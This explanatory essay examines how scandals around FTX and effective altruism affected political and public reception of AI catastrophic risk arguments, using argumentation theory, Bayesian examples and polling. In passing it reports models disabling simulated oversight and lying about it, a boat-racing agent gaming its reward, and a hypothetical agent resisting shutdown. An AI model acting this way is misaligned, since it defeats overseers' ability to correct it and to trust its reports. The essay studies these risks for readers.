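# Guilt by association and the political reception of AI catastrophic risk arguments

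## The arguments about AI catastrophe and the people who made them

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a loss of human control over the technology. It includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but it also covers lesser disasters, such as an AI-assisted epidemic that killed ten million people. Since 2022, scandals and disputes have involved several of the people and organisations best known for warning of such outcomes, beginning with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a large donor to the cause. Opponents used those ties to argue against the warnings. Guilt by association means rejecting a claim because of such a tie, without showing that the tie bears on whether the claim is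 true. To judge how much it influenced legislators, journalists and the public, readers need to know what the warnings were, who issued them, and who already objected to them before FTX failed.

### Misuse and loss of control

One form of the argument is that AI could give people the skill to do catastrophic harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes this case using engineered disease. It cites an estimate that only 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to make a new pathogen. The materials are getting easier to obtain, as the price of custom DNA has been halving about every 15 months. An AI assistant that could teach the missing skills would multiply the number of people able to make a pathogen, and with it the number of those people who want to kill. The attacker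 would then have the advantage, because a pathogen can spread faster than any defence can respond. The omicron variant of COVID-19, for example, infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection.

The cyber argument follows the same structure, with software flaws in place of germs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

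The disease case depends on the doubtful assumption that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the material obstacles still matter. But they report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Misuse is probably the easier argument to put to a legislature, because it requires only a better-equipped version of the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, not a machine with aims of its own.

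The loss-of-control argument asks for more. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six steps, all of them to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and can model what gaining power would do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
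3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and do enormous damage (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power over its future.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Six steps at 60% each, for example, give a little under 5%, which is about what Carlsmith estimated in April 2021. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

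Most of the dispute is over steps three and four. Both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help an agent, whatever its final goal. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. They add that people are bad at specifying goals. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. It found a spot where it could keep hitting the same three targets, crashing and setting its boat on fire, and never finished the course.

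Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that even if power would help an agent achieve many goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will disempower everyone to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but that does not lead Thorstad to rob banks. Thorstad adds that modern language models do not take instructions as literally as the boat did. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

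However, a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Those tests fall well short of demonstrating the catastrophic degree of power-seeking that Thorstad wants to see. Experts remain split. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. A senator or columnist who doubted the argument in 2023 therefore had respectable reasons that were unrelated to anyone's reputation.

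### Who made the case, and who paid

The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe predates its current sponsors. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing. By 2022 its academic advocates included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had published a book on it in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, publicly joined them in 2023. In industry, OpenAI and DeepMind had teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and Elon Musk had taken up the cause. A few small institutes did much of the writing: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. These institutes and their funders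 had the closest ties to effective altruism.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. It was first known for cheap, measurable charity. The movement's own introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500. AI seems an unlikely concern for such a movement, and it became one by two routes.

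Effective altruists judge any cause by whether the problem is big, whether it is tractable, and whether others neglect it. AI scored very well on neglect. *What is effective altruism?* counted a couple of hundred researchers working on alignment, while tens of thousands worked on making AI more powerful.

The other route was longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority. If future people count as much as the living, and there could be trillions of them, even tiny reductions in the chance of extinction are enormously valuable. With a trillion future lives at stake, a grant that lowers the risk by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets, at $5,500 each, would cost $5.5 billion. Critics find this arithmetic absurd, and many effective altruists are uneasy with it too. But the warning about AI does not depend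 on it. Carlsmith picked 2070 because many readers, or their children, should expect to be alive then, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster within a lifetime would worry even people who have never thought about the distant future.

The money came from a few donors. The largest donor named in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna provide most of its funds. By October 2022, Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to "potential risks from advanced AI". Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was a newer donor. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, both gave to MIRI.

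The movement had so few major funders in large part because of its own test for choosing causes. The test favors causes that other donors are not funding, so anyone who follows it faithfully will end up providing most of the money. Conventional philanthropies also had little evidence to judge by, since nobody can count averted catastrophes the way a charity counts bed nets. That left people with very large fortunes who were willing to accept long odds and had no board demanding quarterly results. In the 2010s, most such people were in technology and cryptocurrency.

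The funding arrangement had critics within the field. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, told MIT Technology Review that a small number of funders with "a very particular ideology" selected, knowingly or not, for ideas they already liked. A computer scientist could hold the loss-of-control argument for purely technical reasons and still be paid with Moskovitz's money. Carlsmith wrote the six-step version while working at Open Philanthropy. Because there were so few donors, the disgrace of any one of them would affect many grantees who had done nothing wrong.

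The movement had barely entered electoral politics. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Oxford institute, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million in support from a political action committee that Bankman-Fried backed. Flynn campaigned on economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters, and lost the primary. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", a sign that suspicion of the money began months before Bankman-Fried's fraud became known.

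Many people accept the argument, or at least take it seriously, without any tie to EA. Hinton and Bengio had both spent decades in the field before the movement existed, and neither needed a philosophy of future generations to become alarmed. Russell is a less clear example, because *What is effective altruism?* describes his Berkeley research centre as partly the work of people the movement inspired. Official bodies have since taken up the question too, with more than 30 countries and international organisations nominating advisers to the survey by Bengio and colleagues. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released the first report of a panel of 40 experts from every region, all serving independently of governments and companies. Bengio, its co-chair, said that science cannot at present rule out a catastrophe from increasingly capable AI, whether the AI acts by itself or people with bad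 intentions use it. Those are the same two arguments, now from a body that no EA donor set up. Serving on such a panel does not prove that someone believes them, and several contributors are sceptics, but their participation makes it hard to treat the subject as a concern of only one movement.

### The camp that put present harms first

The most persistent early opposition came from other people who worried about AI. Researchers in what became known as AI ethics studied existing harms, including surveillance, the treatment of workers who label training data, and biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces this work to research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. The alignment side drew on control theory and on a close-knit community intent on preventing extinction. The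 two groups went to different conferences and often talked past each other.

The ethics camp's best-known charge was that catastrophic risk was a distraction. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this case to MIT Technology Review in October 2022, less than a month before FTX failed. Gebru said it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). Gebru compared this to wanting to think about science fiction instead of real people, and objected to drawing billions of dollars into it while people starve.

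Critics who call AI catastrophic risk a "distraction" make several complaints that need different answers. One is that the danger is unreal, so attention to it is wasted. Another is that money, talent and political time are limited, so spending them on extinction leaves less for discrimination. A third is that companies like the topic because it makes their products look impressive and postpones regulation of what they sell today. Müller and Spielkamp add a philosophical complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a later position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that once a framework multiplies even a 1% risk by countless future lives, no present injustice can outweigh it.

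Bristow and colleagues also record the replies. People on the alignment side said that critics dismissed uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and that fixing only today's algorithms might amount to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Some disputed that the ethics camp was short of resources. On this account, the central disagreement is over how likely out-of-control AI is. Someone who puts the chance near zero will find almost any spending on it scandalous. The philosophical objection is a good one against strict longtermism, but it does not apply to someone who fears for people alive today.

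Other criticisms were about the people making the arguments. Critics said the alignment side was mostly white, male, affluent and from elite universities, and that its ideas descended from eugenics. Some used the acronym TESCREAL to tie effective altruism and longtermism to older futurist movements. The group's homogeneity may bear on the argument if it explains what the group overlooked, but the ancestry of its ideas mostly does not, because disreputable origins don't make a claim about what a machine will do any more or less true. Critics already had these ways to discredit the warnings through the people who issued them before the scandals provided new material.

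The two camps were less separate than this suggests, and Bristow and colleagues insist that there are more than two. Both wanted outside rules for AI companies, often backed the same ones, and shared examples. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about extinction, use a 2019 study of hospital software that used past spending to measure how sick patients were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so the software flagged fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. Ethics researchers see this as discrimination, while alignment researchers see it as a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal.

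### What counts as reception

Reception means what an audience does with a claim. The audience can notice the claim (attention), think it true or likely enough to matter (belief), pass it on (repetition), or do something because of it (action). These often occur separately. The October 2022 article in MIT Technology Review devoted thousands of words to the movement while describing its concerns as "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". A senator can repeat a warning at a hearing without believing it, or vote for a safety bill out of dislike for technology companies.

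Legislators, journalists and the public also leave different traces.

| Audience | Attention | Belief | Repetition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hearings held, witnesses invited | Seldom visible; interviews and private accounts | Hearing transcripts, speeches | Bills, amendments, votes |
| Journalists | Number and prominence of articles | Opinion columns, editorials | Wording of news stories, choice of people to quote | Investigations, editorial endorsements |
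| The public | Polls on what people have heard | Polls on what people fear or expect | Social media posts | Votes, petitions, donations |

The traces vary a lot in quality. Bills are the most reliable because their wording is fixed and dated, but most never pass, and their sponsors' motives stay private. Transcripts show that politicians repeated an argument in public, but only sometimes that they believed it. Articles are easy to count but hard to score, because the count includes both hostile and sympathetic profiles. Polls are the only direct measure of public belief, but they are sensitive to wording, and a person who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may rarely think about it otherwise.

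OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Public interest in AI then rose sharply for reasons unrelated to Bankman-Fried, so a simple comparison of the arguments' reception before and after the scandal would mostly measure the effect of ChatGPT.

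## When a messenger's reputation counts against an argument

A scandal can lower belief in a warning for good reasons or bad ones. It is reasonable to stop trusting a drug because the chemist who tested it faked the data, but not because the chemist's landlord went to prison. Most attacks on the people who warn about AI fall somewhere between these cases. Whether they are justified depends on what the critics concluded from the scandal and how far the warning relied on trust in the person or organisation that made it.

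### Attacks on the person

An ad hominem argument attacks a person to discredit their claim. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), Douglas Walton gives the simplest form: this person has a bad character, so we should not accept their argument. Logic textbooks tend to treat this form as a fallacy, but Walton thinks it is often reasonable, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness who has lied before.

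Walton asks three questions of any such attack. Is there good evidence for the accusation? Does character matter to the issue under discussion? Does the attacker conclude only that the person's word deserves less weight, or that everyone should reject the claim regardless of other evidence for it? An accurate and relevant attack can still fail by drawing the stronger conclusion.

The circumstantial ad hominem points to a conflict between what people argue and what they do. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. The head of an AI company who warns of extinction while building more powerful AI invites the same reply. It is fair to ask whether such a person believes the warning, but the answer doesn't settle whether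 AI is dangerous. The person may also have a good explanation, such as a belief that less careful people would otherwise build it first, just as the parent can explain that nicotine is addictive.

Guilt by association makes a direct attack on someone's character and extends it to other people. In Walton's example, from a campaign against Canada's seal hunt, a New York chef urged restaurants to refuse Canadian snow crab because most of the seal clubbers were also crabbers. This put crabbers in general under suspicion of cruelty. Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, a student writing guide, points out that the association may be real. An AI researcher who did take a fraudster's money may still be right about AI.

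The genetic fallacy is broader than guilt by association because it doesn't require a disreputable source. A glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill defines it as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. An example is dismissing extinction risk because the idea first became popular through science fiction.

Poisoning the well means discrediting people before they speak. The phrase comes from the Victorian cardinal John Henry Newman, who accused the writer Charles Kingsley of trying "to poison by anticipation the public mind against me" (quoted in Fallacy Files, *Poisoning the Well*). Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, treats it as a tactic for silencing an opponent. If an audience accepts that everyone a certain donor funds is part of a con, it will take any argument from those people as more of the con, and no reply can help them. *Against the Neutral View of Poisoning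 the Well* argues that such moves are sometimes legitimate. That seems right for a plain disclosure. A senator should know before a hearing who pays a witness, provided the senator still listens to the witness.

Aikin (2025) argues in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments* that ad hominem attacks are often aimed at onlookers, which explains how they can work even though insulting people seldom persuades them. Onlookers learn to hold the speaker in contempt and see how others will treat them if they take the speaker's side. A senator could therefore stop talking about extinction after a scandal without changing any belief about AI.

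### When the audience has to trust someone

Reputation matters much less when people can check an argument for themselves. Anyone can go through Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe and reject one of them or put in different probabilities. The multiplication would give the same result if Bankman-Fried had done it. Reputation matters more for testimony. When a company reports that its model tried to disable oversight, most people cannot rerun the test, so they have to rely on the company's honesty and competence.

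Most expert arguments mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. Goldman (2001) calls these exoteric and esoteric statements in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities. A congressional aide can see why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off, but has no good way to tell whether Carlsmith's third step, about how hard safe systems are to build, deserves a probability of 60% or 6%. The aide needs experts for that, so it is legitimate to ask what kind of people they are.

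Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider can use:

- **The arguments themselves.** An outsider who cannot judge the content may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. Quickness and polish are poor guides, because people can rehearse them.
- **Agreement from other experts.** The value of this depends on whether they reached their views separately.
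- **Credentials and ratings.** These come from other experts, so they too are a form of agreement.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the work that nonprofits had sponsored and in only 5% of the work that drug companies had sponsored.
- **Track record.** Goldman suggests that this may be the best evidence of all.

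The cancer figures are a good reason to ask who pays for AI safety research. An institute whose donor worries about extinction has an incentive to find danger, but an AI company has an incentive to find none. Goldman would let interests decide between experts only where one side is clearly more compromised than the other. Goldman also describes a bias that is harder to see, in which a whole field overstates its evidence to outsiders because all its members need the funding. Luke Kemp makes a similar complaint about the small number of donors behind research on existential risk.

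Track records help outsiders judge experts because claims that only experts can check now may later be checkable by anyone. Hardly anyone today can verify that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts of human extinction are hard to judge this way because nobody would be left to check them if they came true, so outsiders have to use smaller predictions, such as when AI will reach some level of skill. A financial fraud is strong evidence about the fraudster's honesty, but not about the honesty of the fraudster's grantees. Grantees who publicly vouched for the fraudster have shown poor judgement of people, but it would be a stretch to infer that they are also wrong about machine learning.

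### How far a scandal should move belief

Bayes' rule specifies how much a belief should change in response to testimony. Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A professor then says it is true. The reader thinks the professor would say so 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Dividing 80 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, or about 31%.

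Then a newspaper reveals that the professor often exaggerates. The reader decides that the professor would have said the same thing 40% of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 2, the odds to 2 to 9, and the reader's belief to 18%. If the professor were equally likely to say it whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1, the testimony would provide no evidence, and the reader's belief would return to 10%.

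The reader's belief should not fall below 10%, because worthless testimony leaves only the evidence the reader had before the professor spoke. The warning would lower that figure only if the professor were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was, which is unlikely even for a liar. People who conclude that AI must be safe because a dishonest person feared it have therefore overreacted. However, if the original 10% came partly from the professor's earlier writing, the reader should reconsider that part too.

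Now suppose that an engineer also says the claim is true, and that the engineer's word has a ratio of 4 as well.

| What the reader has heard | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| The professor and an independent engineer, both trusted | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| The same two, after a scandal makes the professor's word worthless | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The professor and an engineer who repeats whatever the professor says, both trusted | 4 to 9 | 31% |
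| The professor and the repeating engineer, after the same scandal | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Goldman proves the result for the engineer who repeats the professor's view. A follower who would agree with the professor whether or not the professor was right adds no evidence, however many such followers there are. The engineer's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the professor is right than when the professor is wrong. The engineer could meet that condition by running separate experiments or by carefully checking the professor's reasons for flaws.

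Two people who share a funder are usually neither fully independent nor merely repeating each other. The funder may, for example, prefer people who already worry about AI. Given that the professor has raised the alarm, the engineer might then agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5. Together they would bring the reader to a probability of 40% (odds of 6 to 9), instead of the 64% they would produce if they were fully independent.

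Sharing a funder also exposes both witnesses to the same scandal, but how the reader should respond depends on what the scandal reveals. If the funder had been dictating conclusions, the reader should discount both witnesses and might go back to 10%. If the funder had been stealing from customers, neither ratio needs to change, because the theft has no bearing on whether the professor and the engineer would raise a false alarm. But a reader who had counted the two as independent, and who learns of the shared funder only from the news of the theft, should drop from 64% to 40%. That drop would be a sound response to a fact the reader should have known earlier, though it would look like guilt by association to an outsider.

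### How audiences treated other discredited sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how a source's reputation affects readers' opinions by giving Yale students identical articles under different names. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did. The other articles covered antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

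Immediately after reading, a net 23.0% of opinions had moved towards the article when the students trusted the source, against 6.6% when they did not. Distrust made them less likely to believe an article but had little effect on how well they learned its facts. They answered 84.0% of quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared, with the net shift down to about 12% for trusted sources and up to about 14% for distrusted ones.

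Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss explained it by saying that people remember the content but stop connecting it with its source. Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and a 1973 review recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that the effect does occur, but only when the arguments and the reason for distrust both make a strong first impression. It is larger when people are able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learn the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it.

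If that carries over to AI, people who already knew the arguments when FTX collapsed should have recovered from the news fairly quickly. People who first met the arguments in an article about Bankman-Fried would have heard about the bad source first, so their distrust should have lasted longer. Hovland and Weiss also warned that the effect may not appear when a source and a position are so closely linked that people cannot think of one without the other. An opponent who mentions effective altruism every time AI risk comes up keeps reminding people of that link, which no one did for the Yale students.

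The best-known political parallel is "Climategate". In November 2009 someone posted more than a thousand emails and other documents from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Critics used a few of them to accuse scientists of doctoring their results, although later inquiries cleared the two men at the centre of the affair. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares a survey of 2,164 Americans in late 2008 with another of 1,001 around New Year 2010. Between the two surveys, the share who believed that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. Trust in scientists as a source of information on the subject fell by 9 points, to 74%, which was still well ahead of any other source in the survey.

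It is unclear how much the scandal reduced belief in the warning. Only 29% of Americans had heard of the emails. Among those who had followed the story at least a little, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, and 47% said it had made them more certain that warming was not happening. That 47% amounts to about 12% of all adults, most of whom were already inclined to doubt the science. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported losing trust, compared with 9% of liberals.

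Those figures also depend on people's own accounts of why they changed their minds. A lifelong sceptic might well tell a pollster that the emails were decisive. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in a June 2010 survey, about a third of Americans remembered something about Climategate, and 71% of those could not recall any details.

Other events could explain much of the decline. Unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10%, and people worry less about distant problems when they fear for their jobs. Newspapers had cut their climate coverage to about a third of its 2007 peak. Pollsters had also found belief falling months before the emails appeared. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that the scandal "deepened and perhaps solidified" the declines, and their evidence supports little more than that. By May 2011, belief had partly recovered, to 64%.

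Climategate should have done more damage than Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. The Climategate accusations were about the scientists' own research, so anyone who believed them had a sound reason to doubt the findings. Bankman-Fried was a donor, and his crimes had nothing to do with how anyone studied AI.

More than two years before FTX failed, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed impaired discussion of existential safety as one of four hazardous social conditions, alongside unsafe development races, economic displacement and human enfeeblement. Politicisation is an obvious way to impair discussion, since people who treat a question as a test of loyalty stop asking whether the answer is true. Critch and Krueger also reported that sensational coverage in the style of science fiction had already deterred some academics.

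### Three tests for each case

To tell whether acceptance of an argument fell after a scandal, researchers need the same measure for the same audience from before and after it. They also need to check the earlier trend, because a decline that began before the scandal must have another cause.

If a messenger's tie to effective altruism reduced belief in a warning, belief should have fallen most among people who knew of the tie. Voters who have never heard of effective altruism cannot have rejected the warning because of it. If belief dropped by 10 points among people who knew of the tie and by 8 among people who did not, the tie probably accounts for about 2 points. That estimate is uncertain because people who follow such stories differ from people who don't. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about the tie. There are too few legislators for this kind of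 comparison, so the strongest evidence would be a legislator who dropped their support for a safety measure after learning of the tie, especially if they gave the tie as the reason in private as well as in public.

Opposition that seems to be about a messenger's reputation may have another cause. A senator who votes against a safety bill and complains about its billionaire backers may have opposed it because of worries about jobs in the home state. Other causes can also hide the damage a bad reputation does. If ChatGPT raised concern about AI by more than the FTX scandal lowered it, polls would show an increase even though the scandal had done harm.

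## The collapse of FTX, November 2022

In the autumn of 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was probably the best-known effective altruist. He was 30, ran FTX from the Bahamas, and said he was making money to give it away. Gizmodo repeated his remark, first reported by Axios, that effective altruism was a way to "get filthy rich, for charity's sake".

### The donor

JURIST's news report *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison* puts Bankman-Fried's political donations at more than $40 million in the 18 months before the 2022 midterm elections. Most of the money went to Democrats and liberal groups, and only George Soros gave the party more. People in Washington knew Bankman-Fried mainly for cryptocurrency, on which he testified to congressional committees, and for pandemic preparedness, a cause championed by Carrick Flynn and other candidates he backed. Few legislators can have heard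 the loss-of-control argument from him, so few had a reason to drop it when FTX collapsed.

Sam Bankman-Fried's tie to AI was through his charity, the FTX Foundation. In February 2022 it launched the Future Fund, which paid for work on the long-term future and had AI safety and engineered pandemics among its main interests. The fund's team included William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and had become the best-known advocate of longtermism. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes. Open Philanthropy had given more than that to AI alone by that autumn, so the Future Fund was a large new funder, but the field did not depend on it.

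That autumn the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI risk in either direction. A funder that wanted to dictate conclusions is unlikely to have done that, although people who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to enter.

FTX separately bought about $500 million of shares in the AI company Anthropic. This was an investment, not a gift, but it gave opponents another tie to cite. Four years later, Strom (2026) still cited the investment in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir.

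### The fraud

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and much of the money was missing. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and police arrested Bankman-Fried a few weeks later.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets. But he moved billions of dollars of deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm he had also founded, and had colleagues alter FTX's software so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts. He spent the money on investments, property, Alameda's debts and donations to politicians of both parties. Prosecutors put the theft from customers at over $8 billion. Investors in FTX lost another $1.7 billion, and Alameda's lenders lost $1.3 billion.

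The jury took less than five hours to find Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, Fortune (2023) reported, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors decided against a second trial, which would have included campaign finance charges, according to Fortune (2024), so no jury ruled on those. Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that the judge had stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. The court held that FTX had defrauded its customers as soon as their money went to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it.

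### From missing deposits to the long-term future

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues posted a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, saying they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

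The resignations let reporters connect a story about missing deposits with a philosophy. By the next morning, Fortune had published *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), with a caption recalling that Bankman-Fried had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire". Gizmodo identified MacAskill as the co-founder of effective altruism and mentioned the resignations alongside the remark about getting filthy rich. To connect the collapse to AI, a reader had to link FTX to the fund, the fund to effective altruism, effective altruism to longtermism, and longtermism to fears about AI. Journalists could find most of these links in MIT Technology Review's profile of the movement, published a month earlier.

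ABI (2023), a news service for bankruptcy professionals, summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at top universities had lost grants the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay money before they could be ordered to. Their tie to Bankman-Fried had become a legal and financial problem, whatever their colleagues thought of their work.

Google searches give a rough idea of what people remembered. In the first three months of 2022, only one of the 19 searches that Google listed as most related to "effective altruism" was clearly negative. Between June and September 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of the eight concerned FTX or people involved in it. By then, the overall number of searches had fallen back to its early 2022 level.

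The criticism about judgement had more substance. In the comments beneath the resignation statement, former Alameda employees described a mass departure in 2018 after disputes with Bankman-Fried. They disagreed about the details, but one remembered telling at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, wrote that almost everyone they had asked said Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none had expected fraud on this scale. Lightcone accepted a Future Fund grant anyway, on the principle that it is fine to take money from people of bad character if they give it openly.

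A reader could fairly conclude from this that some leading effective altruists misjudged a donor or preferred not to ask questions, but not that they were wrong about AI.

The best argument that the fraud does bear on the ideas concerns risk. Suppose an altruist with a fortune can take a bet that has a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing everything. The bet gains 2% on average, so someone who cares only about the average should keep taking it. After ten rounds, the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 840. Another commenter on the Forum observed that the real position is worse, because the outcome can fall below zero when the money belongs to customers and the loss discredits a whole movement.

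Longtermists rely on the same kind of average, so FTX is a fair warning to them about where relying on it can lead. People who fear an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes are instead trying to avoid a gamble.

### The Bostrom email and the TIME report

Two further scandals followed within three months. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to popularise the loss-of-control argument. In February TIME magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse by men in the effective altruism community.

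The email gave more material to critics who already traced the field's ideas to eugenics, but it is not evidence about what a machine would do. The harassment report is slightly more relevant to the argument, though indirectly, because it described a community in which people's jobs, friendships and love lives overlapped. People who depend on one another that closely may have more to lose by disagreeing, which makes their agreement about AI weaker evidence.

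### What the public knew

Most of the detailed polling on what Americans think of effective altruism comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement. Its *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey from April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. The organisation also runs the annual survey of the movement's members, and has done some of its polling with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement. Rethink Priorities had an obvious interest in finding that the scandal did little harm.

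The survey's methods were careful, though. Researchers recruited 6,130 American adults through an online survey platform and weighted their answers to match the population. Respondents first ticked the terms they had heard of in a list that included 19 unrelated terms to hide the survey's purpose. Those who ticked "effective altruism" then said how well they understood it and explained it in their own words. Researchers judged these explanations by two standards. The stringent one required something a person would be very unlikely to say without having met the idea, such as using evidence to work out which donations do the most good. The permissive one accepted vaguer answers that were roughly right.

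Some people passed even the stringent test when they should have failed, because the two words are almost self-explanatory and anyone can look up a definition. The list also included "gastronomic realism", an obscure term from moral philosophy. About 10% of those who passed the stringent test claimed to have heard of that too, compared with 3% of the whole sample.

A dispute in 2023 showed why it matters to check whether survey respondents who say they know of effective altruism actually do. The polling company YouGov reported, from a survey of 1,000 people, that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81% of those approved of it. Rethink Priorities' researchers replied that in their own survey, conducted before FTX collapsed, 19% had claimed to know the term, and most of them clearly did not.

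| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of EA | Passed the permissive test | Passed the stringent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, 2023 | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
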